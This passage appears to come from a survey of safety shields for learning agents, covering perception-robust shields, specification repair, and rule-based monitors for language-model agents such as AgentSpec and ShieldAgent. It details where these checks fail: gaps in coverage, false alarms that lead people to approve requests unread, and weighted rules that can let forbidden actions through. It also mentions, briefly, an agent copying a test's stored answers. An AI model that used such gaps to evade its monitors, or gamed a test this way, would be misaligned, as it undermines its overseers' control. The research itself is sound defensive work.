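A shield can allow for perception errors by using a set of possible states instead of a single estimate. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, tested this with a simulated robot that follows the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network estimates the robot's position and heading from a camera image. They calibrate the network, using labelled images outside its training data, to output a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield permits an action only if the rule permits it in every state in the set.

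If the set includes both edges of the taxiway, the rule forbids steering left because of one edge and right because of the other. If the robot may also be pointing off the taxiway, the rule forbids going straight too. Protection against misreading the state can therefore leave the robot stuck, with no permitted action. With the probability set to 95%, the robot completed more runs than with a shield that used only the network's best guess. At 99% and above, it failed less often but got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs.

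Scarbro and colleagues calculated their rule from a model of the robot, but an expert's list of permitted actions would work the same way. The calibration needs only labelled images, but the 95% figure holds only if later images resemble those used for calibration. Scarbro and colleagues collected their images by placing the robot at random, whereas a shielded robot visits some positions more than others.

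Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, also use earlier readings. Suppose steering right is safe only if an aircraft is left of the line, and the probability of this is so far between 0.4 and 0.6. The network now reports "left". In tests it did this with probability 0.7 to 0.9 when the aircraft was on the left, and 0.2 to 0.4 when it was not. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the aircraft is on the left is now at least

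$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} = 0.54.$$

The midpoints of the three ranges would give 0.73. If the shield requires a probability of at least 0.6, it permits steering right when it uses the midpoints but blocks it when it uses the worst case.

They compared such shields in 200 simulated runs per setting. The table shows results for two of the four tasks, using the setting that gave each shield the fewest failures. In the obstacle task, 50 states produce only three different readings.

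| Task | What the shield uses | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Current reading | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| Taxiing | All readings, single estimates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Taxiing | All readings, worst case | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Obstacles | Current reading | 1–2% | 98–99% | about 0% |
| Obstacles | All readings, single estimates | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Obstacles | All readings, worst case | 6% | 80% | 14% |

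Every shield in the table started from a correct rule, but even the one that completed the most taxiing runs failed in a quarter of them. A shield that combines readings over time has to predict how the state changes between them, so an agent without a model can use only the shields in the rows for the current reading. Such an agent may still do well if each reading nearly identifies the state, as in CartPole, where every shield completed 97% to 99% of runs safely at its best setting. The formal guarantee is weaker than these results, because requiring a 0.95 probability of safety at each step guarantees only a 36% probability of staying safe over 20 steps.

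Accurate sensors can also leave out something that matters. In the car-racing tests of the probabilistic logic shield, the sensors did not measure the car's speed. The rejection shield led to more violations than no shield, while a variant that randomly let some forbidden actions through led to fewer. Yang and colleagues explain that when the sensors are insufficient, the agent must act a little unsafely to learn. The mismatch in the policy gradient may also have contributed.

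### Revising a specification from experience

Georgescu and colleagues have a program revise the specification when the environment differs from what the expert assumed. The expert writes down guarantees that the agent must keep and, separately, assumptions about the environment. For the mine, one assumption is that two steps of pumping lower the water, and another is that high water and methane never occur together.

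1. A monitor checks the assumptions at every step and pauses the agent when one fails.
2. The program weakens the assumptions until they fit what the monitor observed.
3. It checks whether any controller could still keep all the guarantees. If none could, it weakens the guarantees as well.
4. It computes a new shield, and the agent continues.

In the mine, the repaired rule requires pumping at high water only when there is no methane. The second test used Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine must rescue divers without running out of oxygen. After training, the oxygen ran down twice as fast once it fell to a certain level. The repair kept the oxygen rule and dropped the obligation to reach divers who were now too far away. Success in the table means keeping the repaired guarantees.

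| Task | Shield | Success in training | Success after the change | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Fixed | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Mine | Repaired during use | 100% | 100% | −765 |
| Seaquest | Fixed | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Seaquest | Repaired during use | 100% | 100% | 59 |
| Seaquest | Fixed, designed for the change | 100% | 100% | 76 |

A repair can start after a single observed failure of an assumption, whereas estimating a small risk takes thousands of trials. But the expert must have written the assumption down, and the monitor must be able to detect its failure. A bare list of permitted actions contains no assumptions to check, as in the case of the cart with worn brakes. An assumption like "pumping brings the water down" is also a prediction, so an expert who adds it supplies part of an environment model.

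Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired specification fits the observations and that some controller can satisfy it, but the expert might still reject it. In the mine example, the repair removes protection against flooding for as long as the methane lasts. They also had to add by hand the assumption that the methane always eventually clears for two steps, because otherwise no controller could guarantee bringing the water down.

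An accident or a person's correction reveals when an action has been wrongly permitted, as in Road Runner. A needless ban is harder to discover because the agent never takes the forbidden action and so never learns that it is harmless. The cooling engineers noticed some of their needless bans only because the old controller was violating them.

An agent with a simulator can look for mistakes before causing harm. In *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*, Pflueger and Everett (2025) note that hand-made safety labels can be inaccurate and replace them with a test of whether an action can be reversed. Their program simulates the proposed action, then searches for a way back to the previous state. If it finds one, the action is safe, assuming that unsafe states are impossible to leave. In a test with up to 3 million actions, the program wrongly rejected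 about 264,000 safe actions at a strict setting and 28,000 at a looser one, and never accepted an unsafe one. It would miss harm that the agent can reverse, such as briefly driving too fast. The method is not model-free because it needs the simulator.

### Rules for language-model agents

Two numbers describe the cart's state, but nobody can list all the situations faced by a language-model agent, which carries out requests by running programs, sending messages or using websites. Its actions can include any command a computer can run. Experts can still write rules for actions with certain features.

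*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a language for such rules. Each rule consists of an event, a condition and a response. For example, before any bank transfer, a rule can check whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, require the user's confirmation. Other responses stop the agent, carry out a fixed action or make the language model reconsider. Checking a condition takes a few milliseconds and doesn't require predicting what the action will do.

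Wang and colleagues wrote 25 rules for an agent that runs Python code and gave it 750 risky requests. The agent wrote programs for 422 of them. In two categories, the programs did not contain the flaw in question. The rules flagged 333 of the 364 programs in the other categories, or 91%. Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so 17% of the alarms were false.

For a simulated household robot, hand-written rules stopped every hazardous task. Without them, the robot completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. The rules also reduced the share of harmless tasks it completed from 58.6% to 54.3%. These results give little evidence of how well such rules would handle dangers that nobody has thought of, because the people who wrote them had seen descriptions of the same kinds of risk used in the tests.

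They also had o1, an older OpenAI model, write rules from examples that covered a tenth of the cases. On the remaining cases, its rules caught 87% of the risky programs. For the robot, the paper says the rules stopped 95.56% of hazardous tasks, but it also gives 95.56% as their precision (the share of stopped tasks that were hazardous) and 70.96% as their recall (the share of hazardous tasks stopped). The first and last figures should be the same, so the coverage may be closer to 71%. One generated rule was so broad that it banned all pouring, which kept the robot from watering plants, while others were too narrow and covered little beyond the examples. In driving, o1's rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios, and hand-written rules prevented them in all eight.

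*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) starts from organisations' existing documents, such as the EU's AI Act and the handbook of the software company GitLab. The language model GPT-4o extracts rules from these documents and translates them into temporal logic, and experts can correct the result. Since some of the extracted rules may be wrong, the system learns a weight for each one from labelled examples. In the simplest setting, it allows an action if the rules satisfied by acting have at least as much total weight as those satisfied by not acting. An action can therefore be allowed even though it breaks a rule. This reduces false alarms, but it removes the guarantee that a shield blocks everything its rules forbid.

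On a benchmark of about 3,000 examples from web agents, ShieldAgent identified 90.1% of the rules that the agents had broken, with a false-alarm rate of 4.8%. GPT-4o with the complete policy in its prompt identified 31.5%. Results were weaker when ShieldAgent gave a working agent feedback after each step. The share of completed tasks that complied with the policies rose from 23% to 51% on GitLab and from 68% to 81% on a map site, the worst and best of six environments.

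### Readable rules and harm that depends on context

A rule about actions has the advantage that people can check it. A bank employee can read the transfer rule, test it on last year's transfers and see why it stopped a particular one. The rule also holds whatever the agent has learned. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of an agent that cannot copy a test's stored answers because it has no access to them, whereas a penalty would only discourage copying. The paper adds that a constraint guarantees only the quantity it controls.

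The same action can be harmful in one context and harmless in another. Pouring water ruins a laptop but helps a houseplant. Sending $100 to Bob is routine if Bob is the user's son, but a mistake if the agent picks a new colleague with the same name. Wang and colleagues note that a hospital may forbid automatic changes to medication doses that a research laboratory would accept.

An expert can put some of this context into the rule's condition. In *AgentSpec*, the robot may pour only onto objects on a list of things that can safely get wet. If the expert forgets to list a plant, the robot won't water it, but it still won't pour water on a laptop. The list is easy to check, but the rule also depends on the robot recognising objects correctly. Some conditions are harder to evaluate than others. An address book can show whether a recipient is a relative, but judging whether a message reveals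 something confidential may require another language model. People can still read that rule, but they cannot verify in advance that the model will apply it correctly.

Context also includes what the agent did earlier. Sending an email may be harmless unless the agent has just opened a patient's file. A monitor like the hospital robot's can record that the agent opened the file, and the shield can then block all outgoing email. This rule is easy to check, but it stops the agent from replying to a supplier about an invoice. Under a narrower rule, the shield would have to check whether the email contains anything from the file.

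Rules about actions therefore work best where the action alone determines the harm, as with deleting the only backup or paying more than a fixed amount. Otherwise, the rule can require a person to confirm the action. That person knows more of the context but has to deal with every false alarm. If 17% of the alarms are false, as in the Python tests, the person may start approving requests without reading them.
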